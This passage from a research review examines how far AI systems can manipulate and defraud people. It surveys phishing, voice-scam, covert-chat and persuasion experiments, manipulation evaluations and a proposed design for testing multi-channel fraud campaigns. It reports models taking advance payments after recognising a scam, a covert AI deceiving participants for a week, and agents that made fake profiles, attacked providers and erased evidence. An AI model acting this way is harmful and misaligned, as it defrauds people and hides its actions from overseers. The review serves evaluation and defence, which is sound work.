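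The paper's questionnaire asked participants whether they would open a photo link from the person they had just talked to, and 93.3% chose one of the two most willing answers out of five. By the same measure, 85% would answer that person's phone call. The abstract reports that 93.3% of participants were "susceptible to email phishing", but the researchers did not send them any phishing emails.

Bi and colleagues report these answers only for the full system, so people might have been just as willing after an ordinary chat. Participants rated the experience higher with SEAR than without any technology (4.73 against 3.03 out of 5), but that rating doesn't measure their willingness to open a link. They rated how much they had trusted the other person beforehand only after the conversation, so the reported rise in trust depends on their memory. They also alternated roles, so the targets could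 know how the exercise worked.

SEAR uses video, sound and social media as inputs to the model, but the target experiences only a face-to-face conversation. The design includes a second step in which the attacker contacts the target by phone, text or email. The researchers tested only the first step, so the experiment did not test a multi-channel campaign.

### What automated calling might earn

In the voice study, Heiding and colleagues also estimate what an hour of scam calls would earn after costs. A human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour. Of the six AI voice systems, three would also lose money and three (Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs) would make $1 to $3 an hour. The researchers therefore conclude that the main present risk comes from the economics of automation rather than superhuman persuasion, though they don't rule that out for future systems.

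A gang would also have to build the system. The researchers estimate that this would take 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour, or $16,120. Recovering that sum would take 226 days of continuous calling with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini and 655 with Sesame. The ElevenLabs figure implies a profit of about $2.97 an hour:

$16,120 ÷ (226 × 24) ≈ $2.97

These periods are for a single phone line, but software can run many lines at once. If each of 100 lines earned the same hourly profit, the gang would recover the cost in just over two days with ElevenLabs and in under a week with Sesame. Hiring 100 human callers at US wages would multiply the loss by 100.

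The estimate is fragile, however, because the profits are so small. Suppose an AI caller costs $7 an hour and takes in $10. If one-third fewer calls succeed than expected, it takes in only $6.67 and loses money, and running more lines would multiply the loss. Nobody in the voice study received a real scam call, so the study can't establish the success rate precisely enough for this calculation.

US wages are also the wrong comparison for many gangs. All else being equal, a gang whose callers cost $27 an hour less than US callers would break even, and one whose callers cost $30 less would match the best AI system. This fits with insiders telling Gressel and colleagues that coerced labour was still cheaper than using a model through an API.

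*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of a delivery-fee scam on online marketplaces, points out that whoever runs an AI scammer still has to pay for the text in every conversation, including those that bring in no money.

### A week of chat with a hidden AI

In the experiment that accompanied their interviews, Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI can build a relationship, which emails and recordings can't show. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic and allowed only text.

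At the end of the week, participants rated the AI higher on a combined measure of trust (*p* = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (*p* = 0.004) and not statistically significant for reliability (*p* = 0.076), so participants seem to have trusted the AI more mostly because it came across as warm and attentive. One participant called it "a very good listener".

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%, or 10 people against 4. Each participant dealt with both partners, so the right test compares the two decisions made by the same person. It ignores anyone who installed both apps or neither and asks whether the rest favoured the AI more often than a coin toss would. The answer depends on how many people installed both:

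| Installed both apps | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. That is plausible, because some people are generally more obliging than others, but the two percentages alone don't establish it.

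The partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, with the AI suggesting a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. If participants simply had more use for a productivity app, the AI would have won even with identical conversations. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have solved this.

The human partners were also beginners. They had six hours of training and took part as one of their regular work duties, while workers in scam compounds may have months of practice. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, so part of its advantage may have come from always having time to reply rather than from choosing better words. That availability would still help a real gang, whose workers may each handle dozens of conversations.

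Of the 32 people who began the main study, 10 withdrew, mostly for lack of time or interest. The withdrawals have little effect on the comparison between the AI and the human, since anyone who left stopped talking to both, but they make each partner's success rate less certain. If all 10 had stayed and refused both requests, the AI's success rate would have been 31% and the human's about 13%.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked it out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than suspecting one of them without being told that either is an AI. Some participants became suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. One asked the AI directly and accepted its explanation.

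The experiment is the best evidence here that an AI can keep up a deceptive relationship over several days. But participants had agreed to chat every day, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

### Debaters, fundraisers and real donations

Larger experiments on honest persuasion have used stronger human opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on an unrelated topic.

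| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's additional effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI, reviewed how well their earlier conversations had worked, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They are a far more demanding comparison than novice scammers with six hours of training.

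The AI's advantage seems to depend on how much text it can send. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points). The average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

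Given that result, the AI's lead may not carry over to phone calls. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes almost two minutes, and few people would listen to a stranger for that long without interrupting. An AI caller might still do well for other reasons, such as patience or knowledge of the target, but it would lose the advantage this experiment identified.

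The claims also didn't have to be accurate to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). A fraudster could benefit from this, since a false story needs plausible details that the target can't easily check.

The fourth study measured compliance. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

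Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 14.7p is more reliable than that ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI, so much of its advantage came from larger gifts. The canvassers may also have been less comfortable typing than talking. And giving part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity is very different from moving £9,000 to an unfamiliar account.

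When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for fraud than for political campaigns, because a fraudster needs the effect to last only until the victim pays.

Changing opinions and getting people to act may also require different skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour. Giving more information helped change attitudes, but they found no sign that it increased action. So we can't assume that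 the AI that wins a debate is the one that would get Ruth to transfer her savings, or that slowing it down would have removed its advantage in raising donations.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers arranged all these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

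| Treatment | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 95% confidence interval for the first change in support is −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true change could easily be zero. For the open conversation, the interval is 16.9 to 24.9 points.

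Part of the explanation is that the covert message often never arrived. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never encountered the message, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. We can separate reach from persuasiveness by writing:

average effect = increase in the share of people reached × effect on those reached

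Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share who had a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the chatbot reached. This is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low reach explains only part of the difference.

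The covert message was also shorter. In conversations where basic income came up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. Researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people may have last encountered the covert message weeks before the final survey. The average effect was larger, at 0.099, among participants who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of that survey, though they may have differed in other ways too.

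Persuasion can work even when people don't know about it. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly presented either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version changed opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant worked much better when people were already discussing the subject.

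A fraudster has an advantage because he doesn't have to wait for Ruth to mention her bank. He contacts her, chooses the subject and can talk about it for an hour. But most people ignore him. In both situations, a high success rate in a conversation means little until we know how many people will have that conversation.

The experiment also offers limited evidence about repetition. The shift in opinions did not clearly grow from week to week, and people whose earlier chats offered more openings for persuasion were no more persuaded, although they had more than twice as many persuasive conversations. But even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment cannot show the effect of daily messages, or of a text followed within minutes by a call.

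### Which parts of a campaign researchers have tested

The experiments cover several parts of a fraud, though usually with different people and different AI systems.

| Part of a campaign | Strongest test | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Emails to 101 people | No action needed (the AI wrote a useful profile in 88% of cases) |
| First contact | The same emails | Clicked a link |
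| Building trust over days | Seven-day chat | Kept talking and reported greater trust |
| Live voice conversation | Voice bots with 240 people | Revealed sensitive information |
| A small request | Seven-day chat and the donation study | Installed an app or gave up to £1 |
| Contact through a second channel | None | |
| A large payment | None | |

None of these studies varied the number of channels. The voice study compared recordings with transcripts, but each participant received only one. In the email software, "multi-channel email delivery" means different ways of sending email. Participants in the seven-day chat study had two partners on one app, who made separate requests instead of supporting each other's story. SEAR's planned follow-up by phone, text or email was not carried out.

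We also can't estimate the success of a full campaign by multiplying the results for its parts. The AI emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, and the chat agent got 46% of its participants to install an app, so multiplying would give an estimate of about 25% of people doing both. That estimate could be too low, because people who click may be more trusting than average and so more likely to install the app. It could also be too high, because they may lose interest after the click, whereas the chat participants had agreed to keep talking for a week.

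Linking the steps could also create new mistakes. The chat agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, and people accepted its excuse that it was feeling forgetful. People may excuse this in a friend, but Ruth would have good reason to hang up if her caller forgot the £640 payment mentioned in the text ten minutes earlier.

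## How AI models are tested for manipulation today

Researchers test models for manipulation by scoring what a model writes, having a second model play the victim, or letting the model talk to real people. These tests measure propensity, which is how often a model's messages use manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how far the messages change what people believe or do.

### Three kinds of test

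The cheapest way to test whether a new model could play the caller in Ruth's case is to give it a goal, collect its replies and count how many contain a cue such as a false deadline. A developer can repeat this test for every new version without putting anyone at risk. But no real person receives the replies, so the test can't show whether they would have persuaded Ruth to move her savings.

Some tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that many leading models did so on dangerous topics, even when nobody had tried to bypass their safeguards. Most such tests instruct the model to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) examines whether models also do it unprompted. Unprompted persuasion matters less for fraud, because a criminal would supply the instruction.

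If a second model plays Ruth, the test produces a whole conversation with an outcome. Researchers can run thousands of these and include frauds that they could never try on people. The results apply to real victims only if the second model responds much as a person would.

Tests with people give the only direct evidence of whether manipulation works, but they are slow and expensive. Ethical rules also keep the stakes low, so researchers measure something milder than the loss they care about. For example, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) counted clicks among 7,700 people. Personalised AI-written emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones.

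### Google DeepMind's study with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. The participants included 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

The researchers randomly divided the participants in each subject into three groups of roughly equal size. One group read six information cards that favoured one side. The other two groups exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues with one of these groups. With the other, they didn't mention such cues and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

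Participants in the policy studies considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and give part of a roughly $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to invest a real $1 bonus in their strategy. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

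The table shows percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Outcome | Information cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
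| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed beliefs more reliably than it changed behaviour. Of the three money outcomes, only the increase in finance was statistically significant. The model also made people more willing to sign a petition: about 40% were willing, compared with 34% with cards.

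Even the finance result is not a close measure of compliance with a fraudster. Participants decided whether to invest in the strategy they had just chosen, so someone who had rejected the model's advice could still invest. The offer also came from the study after the conversation had ended, whereas Ruth's caller makes the request himself and can answer her objections.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, describes the AI as least effective on health. That ranking depends partly on the cards the AI was compared with. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, and 58% of the people who began neutral or on the cards' side moved much further in that direction. In finance, where the cards looked like analysts' opinions, 17% did. The corresponding figures for the model with manipulative instructions were 59% in health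 and 49% in finance. By this measure, the model moved more people in health, but it beat the cards there by only one percentage point. The raw percentages can't settle which subject is riskiest either, because the outcomes aren't identical across subjects.

The comparison with cards is also limited because a conversation can answer questions and supply more detail than six cards, which may persuade people without manipulating them. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts any change in belief or behaviour, however the model achieved it.

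The results also differed between countries. Comparisons of India with the United Kingdom or the United States showed a significant difference in 22 of 24 cases. Between the United Kingdom and the United States, 7 of 12 showed none. (The paper's text gives 9 of 14, but four outcomes in three subjects allow only 12 comparisons.)

Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This is another reason to measure compliance separately from belief. But the figures combine all three groups in each country, including the people who only read cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign or pay regardless of what they had seen, so the figures don't show that the AI had a larger effect on them.

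### More manipulative cues, but not more success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight cues: appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, maligning another group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, making false promises, pressuring the person to conform, and creating false urgency or scarcity.

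The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when the researchers asked it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate.

That increase had little visible effect on people. In the policy studies, none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. The share of people who gave money was almost identical, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 3 percentage points either way. Across all three subjects, the manipulative instructions made a significant difference in 3 of 12 comparisons, all of them about beliefs.

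The results varied by cue. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, so the appeals to fear and guilt may not have made people resist; the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

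*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 233 people and a better control group. Participants discussed hypothetical purchases or emotional problems with one of three AI agents. The first was neutral and tried to help them, the second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

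| Agent | Moved to a harmful option (purchases) | Moved to a harmful option (emotional problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases. Because the control group also talked to an AI, conversation alone can't explain the gap. The hidden aim made a large difference to these choices, but adding tactics had no measurable further effect. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of people who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the agent with only a hidden aim. Tactics may lose some of their effect by making people suspicious, but groups of about 40 are too small to be sure of that difference.

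The two studies show that counting manipulative cues is a poor way to predict how many people a model will influence. They don't show that manipulative tactics are useless, because a model with a hidden aim can choose its own tactics.

The counts are also uncertain. Akbulut and colleagues' AI judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on a set of difficult ones, where human raters disagreed with about 30% of the cues it flagged. If about 30% of all flagged replies were wrongly flagged, the two propensity figures would fall to about 21% and 6%, which is still a large gap. Experts and ordinary raters agreed with each other no better than chance on a small sample of the difficult cases, so part of the problem is that people don't agree on what counts as manipulation.

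This method would miss much of Ruth's case. The judge would probably flag the caller's deadline and the invented danger to her savings. But it might flag nothing in the email, which only repeats a case number, because none of the eight cues covers a false identity or a message that seems to confirm another.

### When another model plays the victim

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a November 2026 study by Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure, ten current models played a marketplace seller who offers an item for free, asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance, and never sends the item. Each model had 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

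The results for six of the models show why a refusal rate can mislead. In the third column, the seller agreed to be paid only when the item arrived, so the buyer risked nothing.

| Model (120 conversations each) | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
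| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |

Kimi would look safer than Opus if models were scored only on refusals and warnings, but Kimi's buyers lost money about four times as often. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other party's money.

Models sometimes took the payment even after recognising a possible scam. This happened in 133 of the 472 conversations where the selling model's messages or recorded reasoning showed such recognition. Some models reasoned that the arrangement was honest because they intended to deliver the item. They considered whether they were being truthful, but not what the buyer could lose.

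*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found a mismatch between how often a model refuses and how it behaves when it accepts. Its test, PersuSafety, gave eight models 472 unethical persuasion tasks, with GPT-4o playing the target by default. Another model then scored the conversations for 15 unethical tactics, such as deception and guilt-tripping. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks but used these tactics heavily in those it accepted.

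That comparison isn't quite fair, because each model's tactics score covers only the tasks it accepted. A model that refuses the obvious frauds is scored on an unusual selection of tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, so it scored its own conversations along with the others.

In the 100 tasks with harmless goals, Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, on a scale from 0 to 2, when Liu and colleagues told it about the target's emotional weaknesses. A test that gives the model no information about the target could therefore understate how manipulative the model would be after researching one. Newer models have replaced all eight that the study tested, so these scores don't describe current systems.

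OpenAI's MakeMePay measures a model's ability to manipulate more than its willingness to do so. According to *I Do Intend to Deliver*, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another that has just received $100. The score depends on how often the second model pays and how much. OpenAI has reported results in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. A high score could mean that the model is a skilled con artist or that the target is easy to fool.

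### Do simulated victims behave like people?

Squire's own study shows that a simulated victim can ignore good advice for a reason a person would not have. The same model played both buyer and seller, and in one conversation the seller, played by Muse, stopped to warn that the deal looked like a scam. The buyer treated the warning as a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model's instructions, so it ignored the warning and paid.

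Using one model for both roles also makes the scores hard to interpret. A model trained to be wary of fraud may be both a more reluctant seller and a more suspicious buyer, and either would make it look safer. Pairing every seller with the same fixed buyer would avoid this problem.

The best evidence on whether simulated targets resist as real people do comes from ordinary sales. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen gave a model the conversation so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

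The simulation closely matched real customers who eventually bought. Among those who didn't, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% weighed up the offer, compared with 21.9%. Real customers tended to say they were busy and stop replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the model that it could lose interest made the simulated customers less eager on average, but mostly because the eventual buyers became too reluctant.

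The simulated customers almost never invented a decision to buy, but their tendency to stay in the conversation too long still matters because it gives a fraudster more chances. If a target has a 25% chance of leaving at each exchange and, if she stays, a 5% chance of complying, she has about a 13% chance of eventually complying. A simulated target who is half as likely to leave has about a 26% chance, even though the fraudster is no more persuasive.

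A simulated user can also be inaccurate because the model has more knowledge than the person it simulates. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies to chatbots that had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulation objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.

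A simulated Ruth with this habit might notice a caller's mistake about banking that the real Ruth would miss. She could then be harder to fool than the real Ruth but also less likely to hang up, and we can't assume that these two errors cancel out. Other models in Huang's study reacted more like real users, so researchers need to check each simulation separately.

Simulated targets may also affect the manipulator's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with a model, the share of replies containing manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with manipulative instructions, and from 8.8% to 22.3% with only a covert goal. They attribute this to differences between real and simulated participants. But they could also use harsher instructions because there were no people to protect, so the switch to simulated participants may not explain the whole increase.

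Most importantly, the simulations leave out the independent check that Ruth can make by hanging up and calling her bank. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), another study of simulated fraud, acknowledges that real people can take actions outside the chat that a language-only agent can't easily imitate. In Squire's test, the most willing sellers often won over the guarded buyer by inventing a name or phone number, and the buyer couldn't call the number because the chat was the only channel.

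Simulations are still useful for testing what a model is willing to do, since that depends less on how realistic the victim is. They are much weaker evidence of how many people would pay. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) discusses earlier research suggesting that simulated participants may get the direction of an effect right but not its size. A developer could use them to choose which versions of a fraud to test with people, but shouldn't treat 61% as a forecast.

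### Thresholds and rules

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities, includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. King describes the threshold as covering models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company used the evaluations in Akbulut and colleagues' study to test Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold.

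Those results are hard to translate into a judgement about severe harm. The study measures decisions about a few dollars, and there is no established formula for using a rise from 52% to 60% in the share of people investing a $1 bonus to estimate how many people would lose their savings. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms. It said it would instead handle persuasion risks through rules on how its models behave and how customers use them, and by investigating misuse.

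As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

Losing £9,000 would seriously harm Ruth, but a developer can't wait for that to happen before testing a model. Akbulut and colleagues therefore argue for measuring manipulative behaviour as well as harmful outcomes. They consider the behaviour wrong in itself because it undermines a person's ability to decide. They also suggest that developers could use it as an early warning if it predicts harmful outcomes. Their results give little support to this second argument, since the manipulative cues had no significant association with what people did.

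The case for treating manipulation as a severe risk rests largely on scale. Akbulut and colleagues point out that a small harm to each person can add up to a large one across society. Sabour and colleagues add that anyone could cause such harm, because giving a model a hidden aim was enough to influence people and required no expertise in psychology. The main difficulty is setting a threshold, because results vary with the subject, the country and the comparison group. A model could fall below a limit in one study and exceed it in another.

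A capability threshold may also miss what distinguishes current models from one another. Squire concludes that most of them can already handle the conversation in a simple scam and that the important difference is whether they are willing to. If that holds for human victims too, developers need to measure willingness even in models that are no more persuasive than their predecessors.

None of these tests gives the model an email account and a phone line and lets it plan a series of contacts. King says Google DeepMind will next study audio, video and images, along with agents' ability to act. Such tests can be dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that some agents it was testing had taken sustained, potentially harmful action against real people and organisations. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service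 providers and erased the evidence.

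## Designing a test of a whole campaign

A test of a whole campaign would give an AI agent a target, a goal and at least two channels, and record whether the target does what the agent asks. It has to measure whether the agent can run the campaign without help and whether a second channel makes the campaign more successful. These questions need different designs, because the agent needs freedom to run a campaign by itself, but most of its behaviour has to be held fixed to isolate the effect of the second channel.

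### What "on its own" means

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five roles for the user, from operator, who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Autonomy is separate from capability, so even a skilled agent has little autonomy if it must ask permission before every message. Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), so a high score doesn't show how much help the agent needed.

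An agent should count as running a manipulation campaign "on its own" only if a person supplies just the target, the goal and the tools. The agent then chooses an approach, keeps its story consistent across channels and days, responds to the target's doubts and makes the request. By this definition, the chat agent in Gressel and colleagues' seven-day experiment was only partly autonomous. It responded to doubts and made its request, but people had given it a persona and a daily agenda based on scammers' playbooks.

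Researchers also need to count how often a person steps in. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents in molecular science, gives a simple measure:

intervention rate = mandatory human approvals ÷ consequential decisions

This formula can mislead in a fraud test. Suppose a safety reviewer reads all 40 of an agent's messages and approves every one unchanged. The intervention rate is 100%, although the agent did all the persuading. If a person instead helps only once, by suggesting an answer when the target asks why her bank needs her to move money, the rate is 2.5%, but that answer may have decided the outcome. It is better to count approvals, stops and help separately and to record the stage at which each occurred. If the reviewer blocks a message, the agent should have to write another without help.

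### Stages, and why their scores mislead

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides a fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information, creating false identities or documents, engaging the target, evading detection and scaling up. The study, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how much models help criminals. A test with volunteers can leave out evading detection and scaling up, because testing them would teach criminals more than it would teach researchers about compliance. Researchers can divide the rest of the campaign into five measurable stages.

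| Stage | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Planning | Whether experts judge the plan workable without corrections |
| First contact | Share of targets who reply |
| Consistency | Share of campaigns with no contradiction between channels |
| Doubt | Share of doubtful targets who continue, and share who make an independent check |
| Request | Share who do what the agent asks |

If an agent succeeds at each of five stages 80% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes the whole campaign only 33% of the time:

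0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Multiplying the stage scores gives the exact overall rate if each score covers only the people who reached that stage of the same campaign. But researchers usually test stages separately, on different people, and then the overall rate could be anything from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if the same trusting people passed every stage, and 0% if a different fifth of the targets dropped out at each one.

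Retries can greatly raise the completion rate. An agent that could repeat each failed stage once, with the same chance of success, would pass each stage 96% of the time and finish 82% of its campaigns. That estimate is too high for stages that depend on the target, because someone who has noticed a contradiction will probably remember it. Retries also tend to succeed on the same susceptible people. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analysed university records and found that people who had clicked on one simulated phishing email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. It attributes most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people.

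Even a low completion rate may matter little to a criminal with a large pool of targets.

Comparisons between AI and human operators can also change from one stage to the next. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports results at three successive stages for phishing emails sent within a large organisation. With common phishing themes, the human-written emails led the AI-written ones at the first stage, 54.7% to 47.4%, but by the last stage the figures were 1.2% and 0.9%, a gap that could easily be chance. A test that stopped at the first stage would have missed this change. With more topical themes, the AI-written emails led at all three stages.

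### A two-by-two experiment

Researchers could test whether AI gains more from a second channel than a human persuader does by randomly assigning participants to four groups. The compliance rates below are invented to show what a larger gain for AI would look like.

| Operator | One channel | Two channels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16.5% | 20.75% | 4.25 points |
| AI | 16.5% | 29.25% | 12.75 points |

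Here the second channel adds 8.5 points more for the AI than for the human. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction.

Everyone should receive the same number of contacts from the same apparent source, with the same facts in the same order. Email and text message would make a good first pair of channels, since both carry only writing. Half of the one-channel group should receive only emails and the other half only texts. If the whole group received only emails, and people read texts more often than emails, the effect of adding texts would look like a benefit of combining channels.

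A later version could add phone calls. The laboratory study in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) used one synthetic voice for all its simulated scam calls, so that differences between voices wouldn't affect the answers. Human and AI operators could likewise speak through the same voice.

If the content is held equal, the agent must follow a fixed story and can't choose its own approach. One solution is to run two studies. In the first, the agent plans freely while researchers count interventions. In the second, both operators receive the same story and may vary only their replies. The second study would show whether an AI makes better use of another channel, but not whether it would have planned to use one on its own.

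The human operators should be experienced persuaders with the same information as the AI and a reward for success. The test also needs many of them. If 20 people handled all 1,430 targets in the human cells and 2% of the variation in compliance came from who the operator was, those targets would provide only about as much information about human performance as 590 independent ones. Having each operator handle both one-channel and two-channel targets would remove most of this problem from the estimate of the channel's effect, because a very persuasive operator raises compliance in both groups.

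### How many people it would take

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at a 5% significance threshold.

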